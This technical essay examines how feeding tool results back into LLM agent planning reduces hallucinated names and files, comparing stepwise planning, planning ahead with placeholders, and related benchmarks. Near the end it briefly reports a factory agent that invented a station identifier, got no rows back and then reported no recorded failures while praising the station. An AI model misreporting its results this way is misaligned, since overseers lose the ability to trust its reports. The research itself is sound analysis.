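# Feeding tool results back into language-model planning to reduce hallucinated entities

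## Plans, tool results and hallucinated entities

An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a file search, an address book or a database, and reading what they return. A later call often needs the name of a person, file or object that only an earlier call can supply. An agent that writes the later call before seeing that result has to guess the name, and the guess may refer to the wrong entity or to one that doesn't exist. An agent that reads each result before choosing the next step has much less need to guess. It is hard to say how much this reduces invented names in practice, because most experiments count finished tasks and do not check the names.

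### A small office task

Suppose a manager asks an agent to find the minutes of last week's budget meeting, see who agreed to send round the revised figures, and email that person to ask for them. The agent has four tools: `search_files`, `read_file`, `find_contact` and `send_email`. The minutes are in `budget_0611_final.docx`, which includes the line "P. Raman to circulate revised figures". The address book has an entry for Priya Raman.

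The model cannot open a file or send a message itself. It writes a tool call, a short structured text giving the name of a tool and the values to use, and ordinary software carries it out. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps. An application sends the model the request and a list of tools, receives a tool call, runs the matching code, and sends the output, called the tool result, to the model in a second request. The model then answers or calls another tool. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, uses the word "harness" for the software around the model that runs this loop and handles failed calls.

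A subgoal is one step of a plan stated in words, such as "find out who agreed to send the figures". It can be correct without naming anyone, but the `find_contact` call that looks the person up requires a name as its argument.

### Three ways of planning

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) uses three short formulas to describe the main ways of planning. In these formulas, q is the request, a is a tool call, o is its result and π is the model. The sign ~ means that the model generates what is on the left from what is in the brackets.

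In stepwise planning, the model chooses each call after reading the results of all the calls before it:

aₜ ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

In the office task, the agent searches for the minutes and gets back a list of files. It opens `budget_0611_final.docx` because that name is on the list. It looks up P. Raman because that name is in the file, and it writes to the address that the lookup returns. Every name in its calls comes from a tool result, except for the search words, which come from the manager's request.

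Planning ahead means writing all the calls before running any of them:

(a₁, …, aₙ) ~ π(q)

Only the request stands in the brackets, and the request contains neither the file name nor the person's name. The plan might come out like this:

1. `search_files("budget meeting minutes")`
2. `read_file("budget_minutes.docx")`
3. `find_contact("Anna Becker")`
4. `send_email` to the address from step 3, asking for the revised figures

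The file name in step 2 and the name "Anna Becker" are plausible, but neither has any support. A planner can avoid some unsupported names by writing a placeholder, such as #1, which the harness later replaces with the result of step 1. Step 4 already does something similar with the address.

Replanning on failure starts in the same way, with a full plan, and brings the model back only when a call fails at some step k:

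(a′₁, …, a′ₘ) ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, aₖ, oₖ)

The outcome in the office task depends partly on luck. Step 2 fails because `budget_minutes.docx` does not exist. The model now has the list of files from step 1, so the new plan contains the right file name. But the file's contents are not yet in the record, so the new plan may well still name "Anna Becker". If the company has no Anna Becker, the lookup fails too. By then the record includes the text of the minutes, so the third plan can name Priya Raman. If there is an Anna Becker in accounts, the lookup succeeds and the email goes to her instead of Priya Raman.

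Otani and colleagues point out that a model replanning at a given moment has the same history available as a model planning stepwise. The stepwise model can use that history after every call, whereas the replanning model can use it only after something triggers a new plan. Their trigger is a failed call, which in their database tasks means a call that returns no valid result. Replanning on failure should therefore do about as well as stepwise planning wherever mistakes cause calls to fail. Where they don't, the history can contain the correct name without anything prompting the model to replan and use it.

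Stepwise planning takes more compute because the model has to run again after every result and process a growing record. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between stepwise and full planning should depend on how predictable the environment is. In their view, a full plan takes little compute and is easy to inspect, as long as its initial assumptions still hold at the later steps. They add that nobody has yet tested this rule cleanly.

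### Two kinds of hallucinated entity

A hallucinated entity is a person, object, file or tool that the model names without support from the task or any tool result. It may not exist, like `budget_minutes.docx`, or it may be real but the wrong one, like Anna Becker in accounts.

Researchers classify these errors somewhat differently. The closest match to the definition used here is a label in *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks. It covers IDs, names, timestamps or URLs that an agent asserts as true without grounding in the user's input or the record of the run. That wording includes correct guesses, which matters for well-known facts that a model may remember correctly. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, separates choosing a non-existent or irrelevant tool from calling a tool with fabricated values. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) treats hallucinated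 actions as a subset of wrong actions, so clicking a button that doesn't exist is hallucinated, while going to the wrong page is only wrong. Under the definition used here, going to the wrong page can be either, depending on where the agent got the name. If the minutes listed two people and the agent picked the wrong one, it made a reading mistake, because the name came from a tool result. The name would be a hallucinated entity if it had no source in the user's input or the tool results, even if the person exists.

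The distinction between the two kinds matters because tools return different results for each. A call on a missing thing usually produces an error. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, built a simulated office with files, contacts and messaging, in which the software looks up each entity and returns an error message if the lookup fails. The check is simpler for tools. The filter in Iyer's (2026) *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* compares each call with the list of registered tools and the values they accept, so a call to an invented `wipe_disk` tool fails at once. No filter of this sort can stop a call to the wrong real tool with values of the right type, because it looks exactly like a valid call. Lookups of people and files have the same limit, since they can establish that Anna Becker exists but not that the manager meant her.

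Calls that act on the wrong entity therefore tend to succeed. In *EmailBench*, a set of 206 email and calendar tasks, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) found that 99.7% of the calls made by the best-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran without an observed failure, but the model passed only 33.5% of the tasks. Missing tools or data do not explain the gap, because excluding the 54 affected tasks lowered the pass rate to 28.3%. The gap does not measure hallucinated entities, because it combines wrong records with incomplete filters and unfinished work. But it does show that a harness checking only for failed calls would have found very few to respond to.

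Tools do not always return an error when a call names something that doesn't exist. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent 219 deliberately altered calls to live commercial services from 27 vendors. One people-search service returned 28,417 records for the job level `vp` but none for `vice_president`, with no error, because the vendor doesn't use the longer term. When a company-size range had a hyphen instead of the required comma, the service ignored the range and returned 160,884 records, the same number as with no range. Bad values produced an error in all 111 cases where the service declared its accepted values in a form that software can check, but returned no error in 44 of the 61 cases where the values appeared only in a written description. (The authors have ties to Monid, the company whose gateway carried the calls.) An agent using such a service can get an empty list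 when it searches for a real person and conclude that the person does not exist, or search with an invented value and get a long list of real people unrelated to the question.

An accurate error message does not always help either. Gumaan recorded a failed call and its error message in the transcript, then measured how likely six very small models, of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, were to write the same call again. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Most of the effect came from having the failed call's text in the transcript, where the model could copy it. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and it can't be assumed to hold for models hundreds of times the size.

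### How agents of 2026 work

Language models that use tools usually plan stepwise. Otani and colleagues call the loop of thinking, acting and observing a common default for running tools. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this loop to ReAct, a 2022 prompting method that alternates written reasoning with tool calls.

Alternating reasoning with tool calls began as a prompting method and is now part of training. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from the Chinese company MiniMax on its own models, describes this in unusual detail. Each run alternates reasoning (r), a tool call (a) and its result (o), giving a sequence r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂ and so on. The model sees everything earlier in the sequence when it writes each stretch of reasoning, so a result can change the plan, which couldn't happen if the model did all its reasoning before the first call.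 MiniMax also keeps the earlier reasoning in the record when the next turn begins. When its researchers removed that reasoning, scores fell, most of all on long web searches and software engineering. Keeping the reasoning probably has a drawback too, since any unsupported name that gets into it also stays, but MiniMax's comparison looked at benchmark scores rather than this effect.

The training data is more directly relevant to invented names. For web research, MiniMax accepted only sample runs whose answers rested on evidence the agent had retrieved, rather than on the model's memory. For office work, a cleanup pass removed runs containing fabricated data, references or entities. If a newer model invents fewer names, the loop, the filtering or both may be responsible, which makes comparisons between generations of models hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and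 multi-turn workflows*, Claude works similarly, reasoning about each tool result before acting on it.

A second practice, by contrast, deliberately keeps some results from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which team members exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the agent fetches a list of 20 people, then each person's expenses, and more than 2,000 expense lines pass through the model. In the alternative, the model writes a short program that makes the same calls, totals the expenses and prints the two or three people who overspent, so the model reads only that output.

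The program takes the employee IDs from the first result and passes them to the next calls as variables, so the model never writes an ID and has no chance to invent one. The model still writes the program's initial inputs, which in Anthropic's example include the department name "engineering", although the question as printed does not contain it. The program can also pass on a real but wrong entity without anyone checking, for instance by opening the first file in a list of search results when the second was the right one.

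The office task fits this method badly. Finding and opening the minutes is easy to program, but getting the name requires reading and understanding a sentence. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* calls the method a weak fit for strictly sequential work in which each call depends on the model's reasoning about the last result. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* similarly recommends direct calls when each result should influence the next decision, and a program when code can work out the later values. In Anthropic's own tests, programs cut the billed input by about 38% on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On customer-service tasks with one or two calls per turn, they raised the cost by about 8% and left the scores unchanged.

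### What each kind of evidence can show

A documented case is a transcript that contains a wrong name and in which a reader can check that nothing earlier supported that name. One such transcript is enough to show that the error happens, and it often shows how. It can't show how common the error is, and people tend to publish cases because they are striking.

If the request leaves twenty colleagues equally likely when the model writes its plan, and the plan must name one, the name will be wrong nineteen times in twenty on average, whatever the model. The arithmetic is correct, but the premises may not hold, because real requests often narrow the candidates, the answer may be in the model's memory, and a planner may be able to leave the name unspecified.

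In controlled comparisons, such as the one by Otani and colleagues, the model, tools and tasks stay the same and only the planning method changes, so any difference in scores is probably due to planning. But the score nearly always measures task success, which is not a reliable measure of hallucinated entities. An agent can name the right person but fail because it stops early, or it can invent a file name, get an error and still finish the task.

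With labelled transcripts, researchers can count errors directly, as *Agent-Diff* does with its separate label for invented values. But the transcripts do not include the same task run with a different planning method, so they cannot show what feedback changed. There is also a selection effect, because most current agents already read each result before the next step. The labels therefore mostly record errors that occurred despite feedback and omit those that feedback prevented.

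An experimenter who plants a fault, by removing an object or falsifying a result, knows the truth in advance. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract values from datasheets, tested a detector for runs that reach an answer without opening or cross-checking the document. The detector caught all 32 planted failures with one model and all 21 with another. However, it checks that the right tool calls took place, so it misses an agent that opens and cross-checks the wrong datasheet. Tests with planted faults also cannot measure how often these failures arise in ordinary work, because the experimenter decides how many to plant.

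## The Lumos case and the experiment around it

In *Agent LUMOS*, Yin, Brahman and colleagues (2023) argued that a planner that reads the latest results is less likely to introduce a nonexistent object or a random entity. Their only direct evidence is one example in an appendix. They also trained small language models to plan with and without these results and compared their scores, but the scores measure correct answers, not invented names.

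Most agents at the time ran on closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Yin and colleagues mainly wanted to get similar performance from small models that anyone could download.

### Three modules and two versions

A Lumos agent has three parts. The planning module is a language model that writes subgoals in ordinary words. The grounding module is a second language model that turns the subgoals into tool calls, which the paper calls actions. The execution module is software that runs the actions on tools such as Wikipedia search, a calculator or another language model.

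One of the paper's training examples asks whether Lowell Sherman or Jonathan Kaplan lived longer. The first subgoal is to query the living period of Lowell Sherman, and the grounding module turns it into three actions:

1. `R1 = KnowledgeQuery(Lowell Sherman)` fetches an article about him.
2. `R2 = ParagraphRetrieval(R1, Query: …)` picks the relevant paragraphs from that article.
3. `R3 = QA([R2], Query: …)` has a language model answer from those paragraphs, which gives 46 years.

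R1 and R2 are placeholders, so the grounding module can write all three lines before any of them runs.

The two versions of Lumos differ in when the planning module writes its subgoals. Lumos-OnePass plans ahead. From the task T, it produces the whole list of subgoals S at once:

S = π(T)

Lumos-Iterative plans stepwise. It writes each subgoal s after reading the earlier subgoals and their executed results e:

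sₜ = π(T, s₁, e₁, …, sₜ₋₁, eₜ₋₁)

These formulas closely resemble the ones from Otani and colleagues, except that the planner here writes subgoals in words and leaves the tool calls to a second model. Feedback also arrives less often than in a typical current agent, because the planner receives a result only after all the actions for a subgoal have run. It then either stops or writes another subgoal. As Yin and colleagues acknowledge, it can't backtrack, so the agent can't redo the first lookup if it returns the wrong person.

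The grounding module has its own formula in the stepwise version, where I is the list of available actions and A stands for the actions it has written:

Aₜ = π(T, I, s₁, A₁, …, sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, sₜ)

This formula does not include e, so the module that writes the calls never receives a result. A name found in a search can therefore reach a later call only if the planner writes it into the next subgoal or the call refers to the earlier result with a placeholder such as R3.

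### The Corliss Archer question

The example in the appendix is a question about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. She is a bridge entity, an unnamed person or thing in a question that a solver has to identify before taking the next step.

*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) uses the same question as a worked example and includes the two passages needed to answer it. The first describes *Kiss and Tell* as a 1945 comedy starring the 17-year-old Shirley Temple as Corliss Archer. The second states that Shirley Temple Black later became US ambassador to Ghana and to Czechoslovakia, and Chief of Protocol of the United States. Only Temple fits the question, but it has several defensible answers because she held several posts.

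Both versions of Lumos began well, with a subgoal to identify the woman. The stepwise version ran that subgoal, got Shirley Temple, and then generated a subgoal to find which government position she had held. The version that planned ahead had to generate its second subgoal without a result from Wikipedia, and it generated one to find which government position Madonna had held.

Madonna is a real person but the wrong one, like Anna Becker in the office task. Replanning on failure would probably not have caught the mistake, because a Wikipedia search for her succeeds.

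The example covers only half of the original claim, since Madonna is a random entity and not an object missing from the environment. Yin and colleagues' comparison has no data from web tasks, where one would most expect missing objects because an agent can try to click a button that isn't there. For these tasks, they did not use the version that plans ahead, because a page changes after each click and they considered the changes necessary for planning the next action.

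The planner could also have avoided the wrong name without feedback, because the Lumos format didn't require it to name anyone. Actions could already refer to earlier results, as R1 and R2 do above, and a subgoal could have done the same in words by asking for "the government position held by the woman from subgoal 1". Once the planner had written "Madonna" in the subgoal, a placeholder in the call could hardly correct the mistake.

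The training data may have encouraged this. Yin and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite existing worked solutions, which usually contain the answer to each intermediate step, as subgoals, actions and results. They describe training both versions on the same rewritten subgoals. The stepwise version receives them one at a time with the results in between, while the other version learns to write the whole list at once. In one of the paper's stepwise examples, about a device in a photograph, the second subgoal is "Answer the country of Nintendo", with the brand name taken from the first result. If many training subgoals contained such names, stepwise training would have taught the model to copy a name from a result, while training on the whole list would have taught it to produce a name it could not have known. This is an inference from the training format, not a finding of the paper, but it suggests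 that Lumos may have been more prone to guessing than a model simply asked to plan ahead.

Other models have made different mistakes on the same question. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) prints a response that shows no search and correctly names Shirley Temple as the actress, but says she was Chief of Staff, a position she never held. That model had the bridge entity in its memory, so it would not have needed feedback to write the second subgoal correctly, but it did need a source for the position.

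A model can have a source and still answer incorrectly. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with a search tool received the question and retrieved text that names Shirley Temple in the role. In the printed transcript, the model still concludes that the actress was Secretary of State. The retrieved text also mentions Robin Morgan, who played Corliss in a live television version in 1956. Choosing her would have been a reading mistake, since the question specifies a film.

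Both responses would count as wrong on a test, although neither names a wrong person. The rest of the Lumos experiment measures only this kind of accuracy, and Yin and colleagues did not count the plans that named an unsupported person.

### Training and scores

Yin and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and trained one copy for planning and one for grounding. They used GPT-4 to convert existing datasets into 55,382 training examples for the planner and 55,499 for the grounding module. For the paired comparisons, they trained each model only on examples of its own type of task, about 19,000 for questions, 19,000 for mathematics and 16,000 for pictures.

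The table gives the results as percentages.

| Test | Type of task | Stepwise | Planning ahead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Yes-or-no questions that need several facts | 65.7 | 60.6 | +5.1 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that combine facts from different articles | 45.9 | 39.2 | +6.7 |
| A-OKVQA | Questions about photographs | 71.3 | 70.1 | +1.2 |
| ScienceQA | School science questions with images | 58.4 | 56.9 | +1.5 |
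| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 47.1 | 50.5 | −3.4 |
| SVAMP | Short arithmetic problems | 63.6 | 65.5 | −1.9 |

HotpotQA is the most relevant test because many of its questions have a bridge entity, and it also shows the largest gain, 6.7 points. GPT-4 judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. Yin and colleagues averaged the scores from three samples of 1,000 questions. The standard error for one sample is about 1.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If an answer must match the reference exactly, the gap shrinks to 4.5 points, 29.4 against 24.9. HotpotQA was not part of the training data.

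The gain is consistent with the claim that feedback prevents wrong names, but there are other possible explanations. A planner that reads results can also add a step when an answer is incomplete, or word its next question better, even when it would not have used a wrong name. Someone would have to read the plans and mark the names that have no source to separate these effects.

StrategyQA is weaker evidence. Each sample had only 300 questions, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 points before averaging. The answers are also yes or no, so an agent that looks up the wrong person will often be right by luck. In the 2023 preprint, a model trained to answer directly, with no plan and no tools, scored 61.0 on StrategyQA, slightly better than the 60.6 of the agent that planned ahead and then searched. On HotpotQA the direct model scored only 23.4, so looking things up mattered more there.

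The gains on the two picture tests are small enough to be chance. One reason to expect little difference is that Yin and colleagues added a detailed caption of the image to the task description, so that a text-only planner would know something about the picture. The version that planned ahead could therefore read part of what its first lookup would have returned, such as "a woman holding a Nintendo controller", and had little left to guess.

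Changes unrelated to planning also affected the HotpotQA score considerably. The tool that answers questions from retrieved paragraphs was GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model far larger than the planner. When Yin and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4, the stepwise score rose from 45.9 to 56.8, a bigger change than switching from planning ahead to planning stepwise produced. A stepwise version built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 reached 50.2. The paired comparison still holds because it keeps the tool and model size the same, but these results show that accuracy depends on many things besides the names in a plan.

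The paper's table of earlier agents includes a comparison less favourable to stepwise planning, between two agents that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. The scores come from earlier work by other researchers. ReAct, the stepwise method from 2022, scored 40.8 on HotpotQA and 64.6 on StrategyQA, while ReWOO, which plans ahead with placeholders, scored 42.4 and 66.6. Under exact matching, ReAct led on HotpotQA by 32.4 to 30.4, so neither method clearly won. Still, stepwise planning's advantage within Lumos did not carry over to these agents, which relied on prompts instead of special training. This is some reason to think that the Lumos planner's weakness came partly from how it learned to write plans.

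More frequent feedback did not help Lumos either. Yin and colleagues retrained the stepwise version on subgoals that each corresponded to a single action, so the planner received a result after every action instead of after every two or three. The score fell from 65.7 to 63.3 on StrategyQA and from 45.9 to 44.3 on HotpotQA. The wording of the subgoals also changed, so the drop can't be attributed to the extra feedback alone. The extra feedback may not have helped because retrieved paragraphs add little until the answering tool has extracted a name from them.

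All of these scores are out of date. In the 2023 preprint, Lumos got 27.6% of steps right on a set of web tasks, compared with 22.6% for GPT-4. A 7-billion-parameter model from that year stores facts about far fewer actors and officials than a large 2026 model, and is worse at following the format of a plan. The direction of the HotpotQA result may still hold for newer models, but its size is a poor guide to how large the effect would be in them.

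### Mathematics and running time

Planning ahead did better on both mathematics tests. Yin and colleagues explain this with a problem in which James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The first step gives nine sprints a week, and the next subgoal is to calculate the total distance. That subgoal would be the same even if the first result were 10,000, so reading the result can't improve the plan.

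That explains why feedback didn't help, but not why the stepwise version did worse, since the two versions should have tied if the results were merely useless. The stepwise planner must decide after every result whether to stop, which gives it an extra chance to go wrong, and it never sets out the whole solution before starting. Either difference could account for a loss of two or three points, though this can't be confirmed from the scores alone.

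The distance question also differs less from the Corliss Archer question than it first appears, because both allow subgoals that describe an earlier result without stating it. "Calculate the total distance" stays the same whatever the first result is, and so does "find the government position held by that woman". Another mathematics example in the paper asks how many ounces of soda someone bought, and its second action is similarly `Calculator(R1 / 0.25)`, where R1 stands for the total cost. The planner went wrong about Corliss Archer because it replaced a description with a name. Feedback supplied the right name, but leaving the name out would also have worked.

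Yin and colleagues timed 100 problems from each of two tests on a pair of graphics processors, and stepwise planning was slower on both. On HotpotQA it took 1,007 seconds, about 1.8 times as long as the 556 seconds for the version that planned ahead. On GSM8K it took 851 seconds against 102, more than 8 times as long. The gap is probably smaller on HotpotQA because both versions spend much of their time searching for and reading articles, whereas on GSM8K the calculator answers almost immediately and the repeated calls to the model take up most of the time. The mathematics examples in the training data also had more turns on average, 4.75 against 3.75 for the question-answering examples.

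## Why planning ahead forces a guess, and how placeholders avoid it

Planning ahead produces more wrong names than stepwise planning mainly when the model's guesses are less reliable than the tool's results. Placeholders largely remove this difference because they let a subgoal refer to an earlier result without naming it.

### The probability of the right name

Consider a task T with two steps. Running the first step gives a result e, such as a person's name, and the second subgoal s₂ asks something about that person. A planner that writes s₂ before seeing e in effect averages over every result it considers possible:

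p(s₂ | T) = Σₑ p(e | T) · p(s₂ | T, e)

Here p(e | T) is the probability the model gives to each result e after reading only the task, and p(s₂ | T, e) is the probability that it writes this subgoal if it assumes the result is e. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao et al., 2024) uses a formula of the same shape for a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. A real model does not compute the sum, and its plans may follow it only roughly.

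Now suppose the second subgoal must contain the name, as in "find the government position Shirley Temple held". A planner that assumes the result is e then writes e's name and no other, so only one term of the sum remains. If e* is the right name, its chance of appearing in the plan is

p(s₂ names e* | T) = p(e* | T)

Therefore, a plan written before any tool results can't contain the right name more often than the model would guess it from the task alone. Thinking longer before writing the plan helps only if it retrieves more from the model's memory. The "Madonna" that Yin and colleagues found in a Lumos plan was a wrong name sampled from p(e | T), the model's distribution over entities given the task.

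A model that plans stepwise reads the tool's result before writing the name. If the tool returns the right result with probability a, and the model reads it correctly with probability r, the model writes the right name with probability a · r. This leaves out some rarer cases, such as when the model notices a false result and corrects it from memory.

The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate a question with three bridge entities. The steps are treated as independent, so the chance of getting all three names right is the cube of the chance of getting one right.

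| Case | One name right | All three right |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ahead, guessing each name at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Stepwise, with a tool right 0.9 of the time and read correctly 0.95 of the time | 0.855 | 0.63 |
| Planning ahead, already knowing each name at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

These figures depend heavily on the steps being independent. Someone who knows the cast of a film often knows what the actors did next, and the same is probably true of a model. Suppose it knows all three names in 60% of questions and none of them in the rest. It still guesses each name correctly 60% of the time, but it now gets all three right 60% of the time instead of 22%, which removes most of the advantage of feedback. Tool errors can cluster too, since a search engine that is down fails at every step, and this would raise the 0.63 towards 0.855. The example shows the direction of the effect under given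 conditions, but gives little indication of its size in practice.

### When feedback helps and when it hurts

With these numbers, feedback helps when the model's chance of guessing the name correctly is below the break-even point of 0.855. The gain is largest when the name cannot be in the model's memory. In the office task, the model could not have learned in training who agreed to circulate last week's figures, so a planner that must write a name picks a colleague more or less at random.

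Feedback doesn't affect the subgoal when the planner would write the same words whatever the result. In that case, p(s₂ | T, e) is the same for every e, and because the probabilities of the possible results add up to one, the sum reduces to p(s₂ | T). The subgoal about the total distance of James's sprints is an example.

Feedback hurts when the model could have given a better name from memory than the tool supplies, and the agent follows the tool anyway. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo got 80.6% right with no tools, but only 59.4% when it planned stepwise with a Wikipedia search. On questions about the 2023 State of the Union address, many of which needed recent facts, its score rose from 52.7% without tools to 64.8% with stepwise planning and tools. The TriviaQA result shows that access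 to tool results can leave an agent worse off. The scores count only final answers, though, so some of the loss may have come from agents that got stuck rather than from the tool replacing right names with wrong ones.

This harm is avoidable because an agent that has read a tool result can still use the model's memory. Suppose memory gives the correct name with probability 0.95, the tool route does so with probability 0.855, and their errors are independent. At least one of them is then right about 99% of the time, and an agent that always chose the right source would get all three names right in 98% of cases. Real agents do worse because they can't always detect when a tool is wrong.

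### How a placeholder removes the guess

The argument so far rests on the assumption that the second subgoal must name the result. A planner with placeholders can write both steps of the Corliss Archer question like this:

1. Who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*? Store the answer as #1.
2. What government position did #1 hold?

The harness runs step 1 and stores "Shirley Temple". It then replaces the characters #1 in step 2 with the stored text and runs that step. The tool receives "What government position did Shirley Temple hold?", although the planner never wrote that name.

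The second subgoal is the same whoever the actress was, so the planner doesn't have to guess her name. The chance that the finished call contains the right name is still a · r, but r is now the reliability with which something other than the planner extracts the name from the result. If r is also 0.95, the chance of filling three placeholders correctly is 0.63, the same as for stepwise planning in the example above.

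Xu and colleagues built their 2023 system, ReWOO, around this idea. A Planner, a language model, writes the whole plan, using markers such as #E1 and #E2 to stand for the tool results. A Worker runs the tools in order and fills in the markers, and a Solver, also a language model, reads the plan with all the results and writes the answer. A typical plan looks up a Wikipedia article as #E1 and then has a separate language model answer a question "given context: #E1". The extra call is needed because the Wikipedia tool returns paragraphs of text, and the next search needs a name.

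### ReWOO compared with ReAct

Xu and colleagues compared ReWOO with ReAct, the stepwise prompting method, using GPT-3.5-turbo and the same tools for both. Token counts (a token is a word or part of a word) are averages per question, and accuracy is in per cent.

| Test | ReAct accuracy | ReWOO accuracy | ReAct tokens | ReWOO tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 40.8 | 42.4 | 9,795 | 1,986 |
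| TriviaQA | 59.4 | 66.6 | 4,213 | 1,341 |
| StrategyQA | 64.6 | 66.6 | 1,686 | 1,287 |
| GSM8K | 62.0 | 62.4 | 1,874 | 1,089 |
| State of the Union questions | 64.8 | 70.2 | 1,840 | 1,049 |

ReWOO uses fewer tokens than ReAct because it repeats less text. For a task with k steps, ReAct sends the model the instructions, worked examples and question k times, and resends the result of step j at each of the k − j later steps. The total number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. ReWOO sends the instructions and question twice, once to the Planner and once to the Solver, and sends each result to the Solver once. Over six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 4.4 points, but the scores they print give an average of 2.6.

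ReWOO did better than ReAct even though its planner sees no results. To find out why, Xu and colleagues read 100 failed HotpotQA runs from each method and gave each run one or more labels. They blamed bad reasoning in 76 of the ReAct runs and 51 of the ReWOO runs. ReAct often got stuck in a loop, alternating between tools. Eighteen of its failed runs reached GPT-3.5's 4,096-token limit, while none of ReWOO's did. More of ReWOO's failures came from searches that found nothing useful (29 runs against 20) or from the Solver giving a wrong answer despite having the right material (11 against 3). Part of ReAct's disadvantage came from a small context limit and a tendency to loop, both of which are less of a problem for current models.

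In another test, Xu and colleagues made every tool return "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 40.8% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42.4% to 13.2%. They count ReWOO's smaller drop as robustness, but its remaining correct answers must have come from the model's memory, since the tools supplied nothing. A reader could not have told those answers from the wrong ones, so ReAct's score of zero might be the better result for an agent that is about to send an email.

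A more recent comparison, *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), found the two approaches about equal. It tested an adapted ReWOO on four sets of tool-use tasks with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The adapted ReWOO scored within 2.7 points of an ordinary tool-calling agent on all four sets. It used 14% to 26% fewer tokens on the three sets with token counts, a much smaller saving than the 80% on HotpotQA in 2023. It could also replan up to twice per turn after an error or missing evidence, so it no longer planned entirely ahead. The planning-horizon trial by Otani and colleagues also found no clear accuracy advantage for stepwise planning.

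### Where placeholders break

A placeholder works if the earlier step returns exactly one result of the type the planner expected. Otherwise, the harness still has to fill the placeholder with something.

One of ReWOO's printed runs shows what can happen when a search finds nothing. The question was who featured on Melanie C's single "Never Be the Same Again" and died in a car accident in 2002. The plan was to look up Melanie C on Wikipedia (#E1), then have a language model name the featured artist from that text (#E2). The search returned "Could not find [Melanie C]" and a list of similar titles. The language model still filled #E2 with Lisa "Left Eye" Lopes, which is correct, and the remaining steps ran normally. The text it received doesn't mention her, so it must have remembered or guessed the name. The placeholder kept a guess out of the plan, but the model that filled the placeholder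 could still guess. With a less famous singer, it could have put a wrong name into the next search.

An empty result may be the correct answer, or it may reflect a misinterpreted question or a gap in the data, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory agent that had to report faults at a bonding station. The model made up a plausible station identifier, the database returned no rows, and the agent took this to mean "no failures recorded" and praised the station's quality. In a controlled experiment with 72 calls to tools that accepted any text, the model invented 43% of the identifiers. The factory agent could read its results, so feedback alone was not enough. A plan with placeholders would have passed the empty result to the next step before the model could question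 it.

A different problem arises when a tool result contains two or more candidates. Another of the printed questions asks who made the 1989 comic book whose film version Jon Polito appeared in. The article on Polito names seven films, including *The Rocketeer* and *The Crow*. ReWOO's extraction step had to pick one title and chose *The Rocketeer*, which led to its creator, Dave Stevens. The answer should almost certainly be James O'Barr, who first published *The Crow* in 1989. The next article says that Stevens sold the film rights to the Rocketeer in 1983, a sign that the comic was too old, but no later step in the plan could act on this. Feedback would have allowed ReAct to go back and try *The Crow*, but it made the same choice, read the same article and also answered Dave Stevens.

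Sometimes the result of one step determines the next. In the office task, the minutes might show that nobody has agreed to circulate the figures yet, and then the agent should ask the manager instead of looking up a contact. Xu and colleagues mention plans that fetch an article about a person and then extract the person's age, though the article may not include it. They also concede that the method becomes impractical when the planner has little information about its surroundings. In their example, a household simulation, the task is to put a vase in a safe. The room contains 27 pieces of furniture and containers, and the planner isn't told which of them holds a vase, so it has to write out a search of every place in advance. The marker #1 can stand for the place where the vase turns up, but not for the number of places the agent has to check first.

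Programs that hold results in variables, as in Anthropic's travel-budget example, avoid part of this problem. Their conditions and loops can handle two candidates or an empty list if the model foresaw those cases when it wrote the code. *I-PTC* (2026) describes a version in which variables survive from one piece of code to the next, so the model can store a long result, print a small part of it and then decide what code to write next. This is effectively stepwise planning in which the model reads only selected parts of the results. In the paper's tests, this version gave the best or nearly the best accuracy for most models and used fewer tokens than ordinary tool calls.

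### Taking every value from a recorded source

A planner that could refer to the earlier result may still write a name directly, as the Lumos planner did. Shrestha and colleagues prevent this in their main system, CGAP, where the "LLM never writes an argument value."

In their running example, a user wants next Monday's forecast for both Paris and Nice, plus Tuesday's forecast for Nice alone. CGAP handles the request as follows:

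1. Ordinary software reads the list of tools and records which named fields each one needs and returns. The forecast tool needs coordinates and a date, the city lookup returns coordinates, and another tool turns "next Monday" into a date.
2. A language model splits the request into one goal for each result the user wants, here three forecasts.
3. A search algorithm finds the shortest sequence of tools that reaches all the goals. This plan contains no values. It records that a latitude is available, but not which city the latitude belongs to, so it contains one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts.
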